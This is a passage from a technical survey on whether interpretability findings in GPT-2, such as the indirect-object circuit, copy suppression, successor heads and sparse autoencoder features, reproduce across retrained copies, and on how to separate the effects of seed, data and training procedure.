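| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" only if the name movers are missing | Their direct effect grows when someone removes the name movers |

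The main measure of success is the *logit difference*, the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. OpenAI's GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, so it gives the correct name about 35 times as much probability as the repeated one (as a geometric mean). It scores the correct name higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

The researchers found the heads by *path patching*, which measures how much one head affects the result along one route through the model. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence, replacing what the head sent along that route with what it had sent for the other version. If the logit difference fell, the route had carried information the model needed.

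Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers also tested each role. For name movers, they computed a *copy score*, the percentage of names that a head would copy to its output. They took the model's early representation of a name, calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that name, and counted the name as copied if it was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Each name mover scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the negative name movers scored 98% and an average head 12%.

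The researchers also found that the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers contains both the repeated name and its position, and that the position matters more. Altering only the position information from the induction and duplicate-token heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads' output did. Altering only the name had less than 8% of that effect. The balance could be different in a retrained copy, so two copies might have all seven roles and still rely on different signals.

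How complete the circuit is depends on the test. With every other head replaced by its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, with a gap of 0.1. The researchers prefer the larger circuit because it behaves more like the full model when they remove further heads. Even so, a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart. If two circuits can fit one set of weights about equally well, lists of heads from different copies can differ even when the copies work the same way.

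### Finding the circuit in another copy

Before looking for this circuit in a Stanford model, researchers should check that the model can complete the test sentences, because one that can't has no circuit to find. The same sentences work for every copy that uses GPT-2's original tokenizer.

The search then works backwards from the output. Path patching from each of the 144 heads to the final scores identifies the heads with a large direct effect, and their attention and copy scores distinguish name movers from negative name movers. Patching into the queries of the name movers identifies the S-inhibition heads, and patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads identifies the duplicate-token and induction heads. Tests on random repeated text can confirm the roles of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott has tracked previous-token heads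 across seeds of Pythia.

At each step, the heads found in the new copy, not OpenAI's head numbers, determine where to look next.

Each role's share of the total effect is also a better basis for comparing copies than its number of heads. If three name movers in one copy each add 1 to the logit difference, and one name mover in another copy adds 3, the role is equally strong in both.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) classified heads in Pythia models by role, then calculated how much of the effect came from the classified heads at each of the circuit's three main levels: the final output, the control of the name movers' attention, and the detection of the repeated name. Name movers needed a copy score above 10%. An average head in GPT-2 small may exceed that threshold, so it would be lenient as the only test, but the study combined it with path patching.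 The results are evidence that the same roles can appear in separately trained models. However, Pythia differs from GPT-2 in architecture, data and training procedure, so the results don't show how much copies of GPT-2 vary when only the seed differs.

A copy's outputs can also provide evidence about whether it uses this circuit. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. *Interpretability in the Wild* confirmed this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. OpenAI's model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. A copy that shows no such increase probably uses another method. An increase is weaker evidence that a copy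 uses this circuit, because many other methods that depend on repetition would also fail.

A claim that the circuit has been replicated may not mean that it was found in a retrained model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls the circuit's task the most-replicated in the field. It tests six search methods on GPT-2 small because that is where researchers established the circuit. This checks the methods against one another and against the original analysis, but it does not test a retrained model. The "seed 42" in its description is a setting of the experiment, not of the model's training.

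OpenAI's GPT-2 medium was trained separately from GPT-2 small, so it offers a partial retest of the circuit found in the small model. A preliminary look in *Interpretability in the Wild* found that, as in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to either name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, with heads that detect the duplicate, inhibit attention and move the name. However, the active negative head, 19.1, seems to help the model by lowering the score of the repeated name, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct one. The models differ in both size and seed, so either could be the cause.

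Backup heads also make circuits harder to compare. Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. Four of these had closely resembled name movers before the removal. Someone who removed the name movers from a retrained copy and saw little change could easily conclude that the copy didn't use them.

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that dropout causes this redundancy, because it trains a model to work with parts missing. If so, removing the name movers should harm performance more in copies trained without dropout, such as those with nanoGPT's default settings. Thomas trained models both with and without dropout, so his models should allow a direct test if they complete the sentences well enough.

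### Copy suppression

One part of the circuit has been retested in the Stanford models. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary text. It found that the head has one main function, which is not specific to names. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score.

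For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object sentences, the name movers correctly predict "Mary", so the head suppresses it. A head that seems harmful on one task can therefore be useful overall.

McDougall and colleagues tested the explanation on the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a particular token. In 95.7% of cases, it was the predicted token.

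These tests work well for comparing copies because they need no prompts or alignment. They depend only on the ranking of the scores, so Stanford's extra step of dividing attention scores by the layer number doesn't affect the head's own results.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. The remainder preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, or 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss. A stricter version, which let the head attend only on the basis of the predicted token, preserved 25%. This rose to 61% after the researchers allowed for related words and adjusted the scores for each token.

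Other heads can also score high on this measure. Keeping only one half of the mechanism (either the attention rule or the output rule) preserved more than half the effect of many heads that do not specialize in copy suppression. In a retrained copy, it would be better to compute the score for every late head and see whether one stands out than to look for a value near 76.9%.

McDougall and colleagues discuss retrained models only briefly. In an appendix about why such heads form, they mention that the strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 small and the Stanford GPT models. Heads with this role therefore probably form even when the seed, data and training procedure change. But they don't give results for each seed, and they analyzed only OpenAI's head 10.7 in detail. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out most clearly on the attention test were among the three most negative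 heads on the indirect-object task. Pythia models have weaker examples.

One theory in the appendix is that negative heads form because GPT-2 and the Stanford models use the same matrix to read and predict tokens. This biases them toward predicting the current token again, which a negative head could counteract. Pythia has separate matrices and weaker negative heads, which fits the theory, but it was also trained without dropout and on different data. The ten GPT-2 small models from Bali and colleagues could be a better test because they have separate matrices and were trained on OpenWebText. A strong negative head in them would count against the theory, but not finding one would be weaker evidence for it, because their training procedure differs from Stanford's in other ways.

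Copy suppression also makes ablation results harder to compare. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the score of "Mary" and the negative heads subtract 1.5. Removing the name movers leaves the negative heads with nothing to suppress, so the score falls by only 1.5. McDougall and colleagues call this *self-repair*. They estimate that the two negative heads account for 39% of it in the indirect-object task, and backup heads explain much of the rest. Two copies with equally strong name movers could respond differently to the same ablation because their negative heads differ. Measuring a head's direct effect in the intact model avoids this problem.

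### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that map an item in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". They test a head on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. For each item, they calculate what the head would output if it attended only to that item. The head passes if it raises the score of the next item more than that of any other item in the sequence. Its *successor score* is the proportion of items for which it passes, and a head with a successor score above one half counts as a successor head.

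This definition applies unchanged to any GPT-2. Gould and colleagues tracked the best successor score of Stanford's medium model c through its training and saw a successor head emerge. They also found that a Stanford medium model called Celebrimbor, very probably the same one, represents numbers by their last digit, as Pythia-1.4B does. For example, Celebrimbor's internal directions for "2", "32" and "172" are similar.

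So a successor head can form in a GPT-2 trained with new weights on new data. One Stanford seed can't show how reliably this happens, but the four other medium models could be checked too. OpenAI's models give some reason for caution, because GPT-2 small has a successor head but Gould and colleagues list GPT-2 Large as having none. Under their definition, the best score in a model without one could be 10% or 49%, so reports should give the best score for each copy.

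A successor score also measures only part of what a head does. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers examined text where the successor head improved the prediction, and found that predicting the next item in a sequence accounted for 38% of the total improvement. The same head also helped predict acronyms and copy earlier tokens. The researchers did this detailed analysis only on Pythia, so it is unclear whether GPT-2's successor heads perform the same other tasks, or whether these tasks vary between seeds. Two copies could have successor heads with equal scores that behave quite differently on most text.

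### Greater-than, and two methods on one model

Differences between two circuits do not always come from the models. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. They identified MLP neurons that together raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. For individual neurons, they plotted a grid of the effect on each possible answer for each starting year.

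*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines the same task in GPT-2 small with a different method. It uses *cross-layer transcoders*, which are networks trained to imitate the MLPs. At each layer, they read the MLP's input and use a few active features to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. On average, 79 of the 589,824 features were active at once. The imitation is imperfect, with a token accuracy of 59%.

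Goodfire selected the most influential features for the prompt about 1711, then drew the same kind of grid for them. Some results agreed with the earlier study. Several of the strongest features raised the scores of large numbers and lowered those of small ones, and the grids had a broadly similar structure.

Other results did not agree. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a comparison. Goodfire also found features that promoted even numbers after an odd starting year, and others that promoted multiples of five. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

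Both studies analysed GPT-2 small itself, so these differences can't come from the seed, the training text or the training procedure. One likely cause is the choice of prompts. Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts, whereas Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, which would favour features specific to 1711. Goodfire suggests that using more prompts might give a cleaner circuit. It also warns that the grids, designed for ordinary neurons, may not suit transcoder features, which write to several layers at once and interact with one another.

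If one group had analysed the neurons of OpenAI's GPT-2 and another had trained transcoders on a Stanford model, they could have found exactly these differences and attributed them to retraining. To compare the greater-than circuit in two copies, researchers therefore have to use the same method and prompts on both. Neuron numbers don't carry over between copies, but researchers can draw the grid for every neuron in the later layers of each copy and look for those that favour later years. Adding up the effects of all the neurons in a layer is also useful, because two copies may divide the greater-than comparison differently among them.

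The search should also include attention heads. Gould and colleagues found that the successor head in Pythia-1.4B scores all later items in a sequence higher than earlier ones, not just the next item. A retrained GPT-2 might therefore do part of the comparison in a successor head, and a search limited to MLP neurons would miss it.

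## Comparing features found by sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers compare *features* instead. They usually find these with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. But two SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 with different random seeds find partly different features.

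### What an SAE learns

For each token, the SAE reads an activation vector **x**, such as the 768 numbers of the residual stream at layer 6, and computes

**z** = ReLU(W_enc **x** + b_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector **z** contains one activation per feature, and each feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The reconstruction **x̂** adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training lowers

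loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, increases with the size of the activations, so training pushes most of them to zero. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and use *TopK*, which keeps only the *k* largest activations for each token.

Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) describes 12 SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, each with about 25,000 features. At layer 6, about 50 features were active on an average token. Replacing the model's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss from 3.3 to 3.44.

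When SAEs find different features in two models, the models may differ, or the SAEs may have picked different features from similar models. Suppose 40% of the features in one GPT-2 have a match in another. If two SAEs trained on the first model share only 50% of their features, the 40% is weak evidence that the models differ, because most of the mismatch also appears between SAEs trained on the same model. If the two SAEs share 95%, the same 40% suggests a large difference between the models. The disagreement between SAEs trained on the same model is the *noise floor*, and researchers should measure it before comparing models.

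### Two SAEs on one model

EleutherAI, the non-profit group behind the Pythia models, trained two TopK SAEs on the MLP at layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed.

The researchers paired the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. About 53% of features met both conditions. Adding a third SAE reduced the share of features found only in the first from 47% to 35%.

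The accompanying paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), describes the same setting and matching rule but reports 42%, without explaining the difference. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. Overlap fell as the SAEs got larger or used more active features per token, and rose with longer training.

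Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So when a clear feature seems to be missing from another GPT-2, the second SAE may just have happened not to learn it.

The best measurement for GPT-2 comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Features reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average, but few were close to this average. About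 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training for up to 10 billion tokens reduced the share of these rarely reappearing features to about 8%, where it levelled off.

Agreement in other studies ranges from near-complete to almost none. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 features, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared much larger SAEs.

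| Study | Model and SAE size | Rule for a match | Overlap between SAE seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason* | ORZ-7B, 15 features | One-to-one, cosine above 0.7 | 93.3% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Nearest decoder direction, cosine at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| EleutherAI; Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | One-to-one, encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 53%; 42% |
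| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Same as above | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 and Llama, 8 features per dimension | Each is the other's nearest neighbour, cosine threshold 0.7 | 1.1% to 3.9% |

Dictionary size explains part of this range. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of features in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also allowed twice as many active features per token. But size can't explain the last row of the table, because the GPT-2 SAEs agreed far more often than those in the pruning study despite having about 21 features per dimension rather than 8. One-to-one matching is probably not the reason either, since both Gerasimov et al. and Paulo and Belrose found that it gave nearly the same results as taking the nearest direction. Training length may have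 contributed. Because agreement varies this much between studies, the noise floor has to be measured again in each one.

### Why the most important features match worst

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that matter most to GPT-2 are less likely than randomly chosen ones to have a match in another SAE. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. On average, 47 of GPT-2's top 50 had no match. In the five worst-affected models, including GPT-2, a random 50 would contain only 19 to 27 features without a match.

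The cause is the very large activations that GPT-2 uses for its attention sink, which make one direction account for 97% of the variance in the middle of the network. A TopK SAE has to reconstruct this direction, but it can do so in many ways.

Suppose the model's activation is (10, 0, 0). One SAE could reconstruct it from the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each scaled by 8.33. Another could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) with the same scaling. Both reconstructions are exact, but each direction from one SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with either direction from the other. Removing the first SAE's first feature leaves (5, −6.67, 0), because nothing cancels the second feature's −6.67 component. The model's loss rises, so the removed feature looks important.

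An L1 penalty discourages such pairs because their activations add up to 16.7, while a single feature along (1, 0, 0) would have an activation of only 10. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty of this kind to their TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and reconstruction hardly changed.

A simpler fix for an existing SAE is to leave out of the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. When Delisle and Tan did this for GPT-2, 77.5% of the 50 most important remaining features had a match.

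Gerasimov and colleagues seem to disagree, reporting that reproducible features matter more. Masking these features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than masking four times as many unstable ones. But they masked random samples, and only about 1% of a dictionary's features rebuild the dominant direction. Both results can be true, so a researcher who compares only the "top features" of two GPT-2 models could get a much worse match than one who compares whole dictionaries.

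### Making features more consistent

The easiest way to lower the noise floor is to choose a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several at the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | In at least 95% of SAEs | In at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
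| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

SAEs with an L1 penalty reconstruct the activations less accurately, but they may still be worth using to compare models. Earlier studies reported that SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and did not use TopK.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined several SAEs by pooling the features from separate runs, removing near-duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had more reproducible features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts which features will reappear from six statistics, and tests whether a predictor fitted on one model works on others. *Position*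 (2025) argues that the field should prioritize consistency, and proposes reporting the average similarity between matched features in two dictionaries.

Some features may not reappear consistently in different SAEs because they have no unique directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different SAEs occupied much the same region of GPT-2's activation space, even though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had directions spread across the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two GPT-2 models could likewise use the same region while their SAEs divide it into different features.

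A feature can have a convincing explanation without being real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations could still score highly, but few features reappeared across seeds.

### Matching features between models

Feature directions are comparable between two SAEs on one model, but not between retrained models, whose residual streams may be rotated differently.

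McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether an SAE trained on one model works on another, using nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. The SAE reconstructed the other model's activations worse than predicting their average would. McCann then used a batch of activations to find the rotation that best aligned the two models. With that rotation, the variance the SAE explained was within 0.025 of what it explained on its own model.

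This is good evidence that a rotation explains much of the difference, but weaker evidence that the individual features match. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for at least 70% of the variance in every model they examined, including a version of Pythia-70M, so aligning that direction alone could restore much of the score. In GPT-2, their SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variance but left about 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

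One of McCann's results is also hard to reconcile with the others. Before any rotation, 98% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best similarity was above 0.9. If the streams differed by a random rotation, the best similarity should usually be below 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose suspect a similar effect in an earlier comparison of SAEs on different layers of Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind had initialized them all with the same seed. Giving each SAE in a comparison its own seed is safest.

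Researchers can also match features without alignment by correlating their activations, as they do with neurons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) matched features this way for pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models. It then used SVCCA, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations, to test whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models.

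SVCCA was 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Groups of features with related meanings also matched well; for example, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. But Lan and colleagues first removed features for things like punctuation, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Only about 10% to 30% of pairs remained, so the high scores apply only to the best-matched part of each dictionary. Random pairings are also an easy baseline. Beating them shows that the similarity isn't due to chance, but not whether it is close to what two SAEs trained on the same model would achieve.

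A third approach learns a map from one model's activations to the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps of the form

**x**_B ≈ **x**_A P + b

between GPT-2 small and medium, and between pairs of Pythia and Gemma models. The GPT-2 models were OpenAI's, so they differed in size as well as in their random weights. To test a map, the researchers ran the first half of one model, mapped its activations, and finished the computation in the other. Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for small alone and 2.77 for medium alone. The medium model could clearly use the small model's activations, but it couldn't supply what they lacked.

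The same maps can transfer an SAE's weights. Chen and colleagues found that transferred SAEs beat random ones but were clearly worse than SAEs trained on the target model. In the Gemma pair, the share of unexplained variance doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the smaller model has fewer dimensions, a limit that wouldn't apply between two copies of GPT-2 small. However, P can stretch the activation space as well as rotate it, so a good fit using P shows less similarity than one using only a rotation.

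### One dictionary for both models

A *crosscoder* avoids matching altogether by learning one set of features for two models. It reads both models' activations for the same token and reconstructs each from the same feature activations:

**z** = ReLU(W_A **x**_A + W_B **x**_B + b)

loss = ‖**x**_A − **x̂**_A‖² + ‖**x**_B − **x̂**_B‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ (‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

Here **d**ᵢᴬ and **d**ᵢᴮ are the directions of feature *i* in the two models, and their lengths are free to vary. If a feature is useful only for model A, the penalty shrinks its direction in B. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares checkpoints from training, uses this to calculate a *relative decoder norm*. For two models it is

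r = ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖ / (‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

A feature with length 0.9 in model A and 1.1 in model B has r = 0.55 and counts as shared. One with lengths 1.0 and 0.05 has r = 0.05, so it belongs almost entirely to model A.

Researchers have mostly used crosscoders to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of it. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) comes closer to comparing retrained GPT-2 models because it uses two models trained separately from scratch, an ordinary (dense) model and a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features (r between 0.3 and 0.7) and 910 specific to the MoE. But according to the paper, the usual training objective overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ substantially.

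*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a partial remedy that reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared features so that the rest can specialize. Each reserved feature must have the same direction in both models. This constraint would make sense for two retrained GPT-2 models only after their residual streams were aligned.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error, where a shared feature looks specific to one side. *ChronoLens* (2026), which studies how language changes over time, notes that an L1 penalty can cause this by shrinking the feature unevenly. As a control, it trains a second crosscoder on two sides with no systematic difference. It accepts a result only if the main crosscoder has at least twice as many side-specific features as the control. For GPT-2, one could train the control on a model and a rotated copy of it, which should share every feature.

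The features a crosscoder finds also depend on its own training seed. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, and only 3–4% of the top 50 features had a match across seeds. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised the share to 83–93%.

*Universal SAEs*, which Lan and colleagues mention alongside crosscoders, have a stricter requirement that the features computed from one model reconstruct the activations of the others. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary on four language models. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that rewards reconstruction across models, the cross-model score fell from 0.602 to 0.042, while the overall score stayed at about 0.94. A single dictionary can thus describe several models well without finding much that they have in common.

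### Testing retrained GPT-2 models

None of these comparisons used retrained copies of GPT-2. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists six SAE releases for GPT-2 small, all for OpenAI's weights. There appear to be no public SAEs for the Stanford models or other retrained copies, though someone may have uploaded some without publishing a paper. An SAE trained on OpenAI's model would probably fail on a Stanford model without alignment, as happened between Pythia seeds.

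Training three new SAEs on each of two Stanford models would take only about 18 hours, since Bloom needed about three hours to train an SAE with 25,000 features. This would give three pairs of SAEs to compare within each model and nine between the models. All 15 comparisons should use the same SAE settings and matching rule. Activation correlation works both within and between models. EleutherAI's 53% is a noise floor for decoder and encoder directions, so it can't be compared with a correlation score.

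If a feature appears in every SAE on one model and in none on the other, the SAEs' seeds are less likely to explain the difference. The second model may still represent the same property, but its SAEs may divide it up differently. To check, researchers can try to predict the feature's activation from the second model's 768 residual-stream values, as they would for a neuron whose function is split among several neurons. If the prediction is accurate on new text, both models contain the information, and only the way their SAEs divide it into features differs.

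## Telling the effects of seed, data and training procedure apart

When a difference between two GPT-2 models exceeds the noise floor, finding its cause requires comparing models that differ in only one respect. Each version needs to be trained with several seeds, because any single run may be unusual. Few published experiments on GPT-2 meet this standard. Below, a *recipe* means a model's training data and training procedure together, so two models with the same recipe differ only in their seeds.

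### OpenAI against Stanford

OpenAI's GPT-2 small differs from the small Stanford models in seed, data and training procedure, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one. If a head appears in OpenAI's model but in none of Stanford's, one or more of these differences could be responsible. The differences in procedure probably include the length of training. Each Stanford model processed about 210 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 524,288), half of Thomas's rough estimate for OpenAI's model.

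The Stanford models can still answer a narrower question, which is whether a new seed alone would be likely to produce a difference this large. Suppose a researcher scores how strongly each model shows some trait, and the five Stanford models score 0.62, 0.58, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.65. Their mean is 0.62 and their standard deviation *s* is 0.059. The 95% prediction interval for a sixth model with the same recipe is

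mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n) = 0.62 ± 2.78 × 0.059 × √1.2, or about 0.44 to 0.80

where *n* is the number of models and *t* allows for the uncertainty of estimating the spread from so few of them.

If OpenAI's model scores 0.90, it lies well outside this interval. A sixth Stanford model would score that far from the mean only about one time in 80, so the seed is unlikely to explain the difference. The cause could be the data, the training procedure or both. There is only one OpenAI model of this size, so nobody knows whether 0.90 is typical for OpenAI's data and procedure or unusually high by chance.

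Even if a score fell inside the interval, OpenAI's recipe could still have a considerable effect on the score, because the interval is 0.36 wide. The calculation also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which five models are too few to confirm.

One faulty model can distort the interval too. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) left out seed 21 at both sizes because of a known issue with the medium model trained from it, which they don't describe. If the medium models are lettered in seed order, as the small ones are, that model is model a, the one whose universal neurons Gurnee and colleagues counted. Their count would be worth repeating from another of the five medium models.

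### Changing one factor at a time

To find the cause of a difference, a researcher can train several models with one recipe, change one thing, and train several more. Here is how that might look for the same trait, again with invented scores:

| Recipe | Scores from five seeds | Mean | Difference from Stanford's recipe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's | 0.62, 0.58, 0.70, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.62 | |
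| Same procedure, different corpus | 0.66, 0.60, 0.59, 0.71, 0.64 | 0.64 | +0.02 (−0.06 to +0.10) |
| Same corpus, no dropout | 0.84, 0.79, 0.91, 0.80, 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.22 (+0.14 to +0.30) |

Removing dropout clearly raises the score. The new corpus has no detectable effect, although these results can't rule out an increase of up to 0.10. Another model without dropout would probably score between 0.69 and 0.99, so a difference in dropout would be enough to explain the 0.90 that OpenAI's model scored. Dropout may still not be the cause, because nobody knows what dropout rate OpenAI used, and training on WebText might have the same effect.

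Repeated runs make smaller effects detectable. A single model trained with a new recipe would have to differ from the Stanford mean by about 0.18 to stand out, but the mean of five such models would need a difference of only about 0.09.

Researchers can easily change two things at once without noticing. A run as long as Stanford's goes through OpenWebText many times, but FineWeb is so large that the same run would never repeat a page. Swapping one for the other therefore changes both the text and the amount of repetition, unless the researcher cuts FineWeb down to the same size. Changing the training procedure can also slow learning, so the researcher has to decide whether to compare the models after equal numbers of steps or at equal loss. Doing both is safest, because a trait that differs at equal steps but not at equal loss may appear later under one procedure than the other.

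Factors can also interact. A new corpus and a new optimizer might each have little effect alone but a large one together, and changing one factor at a time would miss this. Training all four combinations of two corpora and two optimizers would reveal it.

### Attention sinks and very large activations

Researchers have used retraining to trace the causes of attention sinks further than those of any other GPT-2 trait. Attention sinks occur with extremely large values in the residual stream, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call *massive activations* in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. These values are above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In GPT-2, they appear only at the first position.

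These values hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set four such values to zero in another model, LLaMA2-7B, its predictions collapsed. Setting them to their averages instead barely changed performance. The values evidently act as constants that the model's predictions depend on.

Sun and colleagues suspected that models learn massive activations as a way to add a constant to the output of their attention heads. The activations draw attention to the token that has them, and what the heads copy from that token is nearly the same at every position. To test this, they trained three GPT-2 models with nanoGPT for 50,000 steps each. One was standard, and one had an extra learned token at the start of every text. In the third, every head had an additional learned key **k′** and value **v′**, which it could attend to like those of any token:

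attention = softmax(Q [Kᵀ **k′**] / √64) [V; **v′**]

The three models had the same validation score, 3.04. (The paper calls this perplexity, but it must be the loss, since a perplexity of 3.04 is far too low for GPT-2.) Massive activations developed in the first two models but not in the third, where most attention went to the extra key. Three other ways of adding constants to attention did not prevent them. Sun and colleagues don't mention repeating any run with another seed. Still, massive activations developed in five of their six designs, so a standard GPT-2 probably develops them whatever its seed.

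Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, removed the need for a sink by changing the formula for attention weights. In their version, called softmax-1, a token with raw attention score sᵢ receives the weight

exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The 1 in the denominator lets the weights add up to less than one. If ten tokens all have a score of −4, ordinary attention gives each of them 10%. Softmax-1 gives all ten a combined weight of only 15%, so the head can stay nearly inactive without an attention sink.

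Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters on C4, with either ordinary attention or softmax-1. With ordinary attention, the first token received the most attention in 53% of cases, counting each head at each position as one case. With softmax-1, this happened in 2% of cases. The models predicted text equally well.

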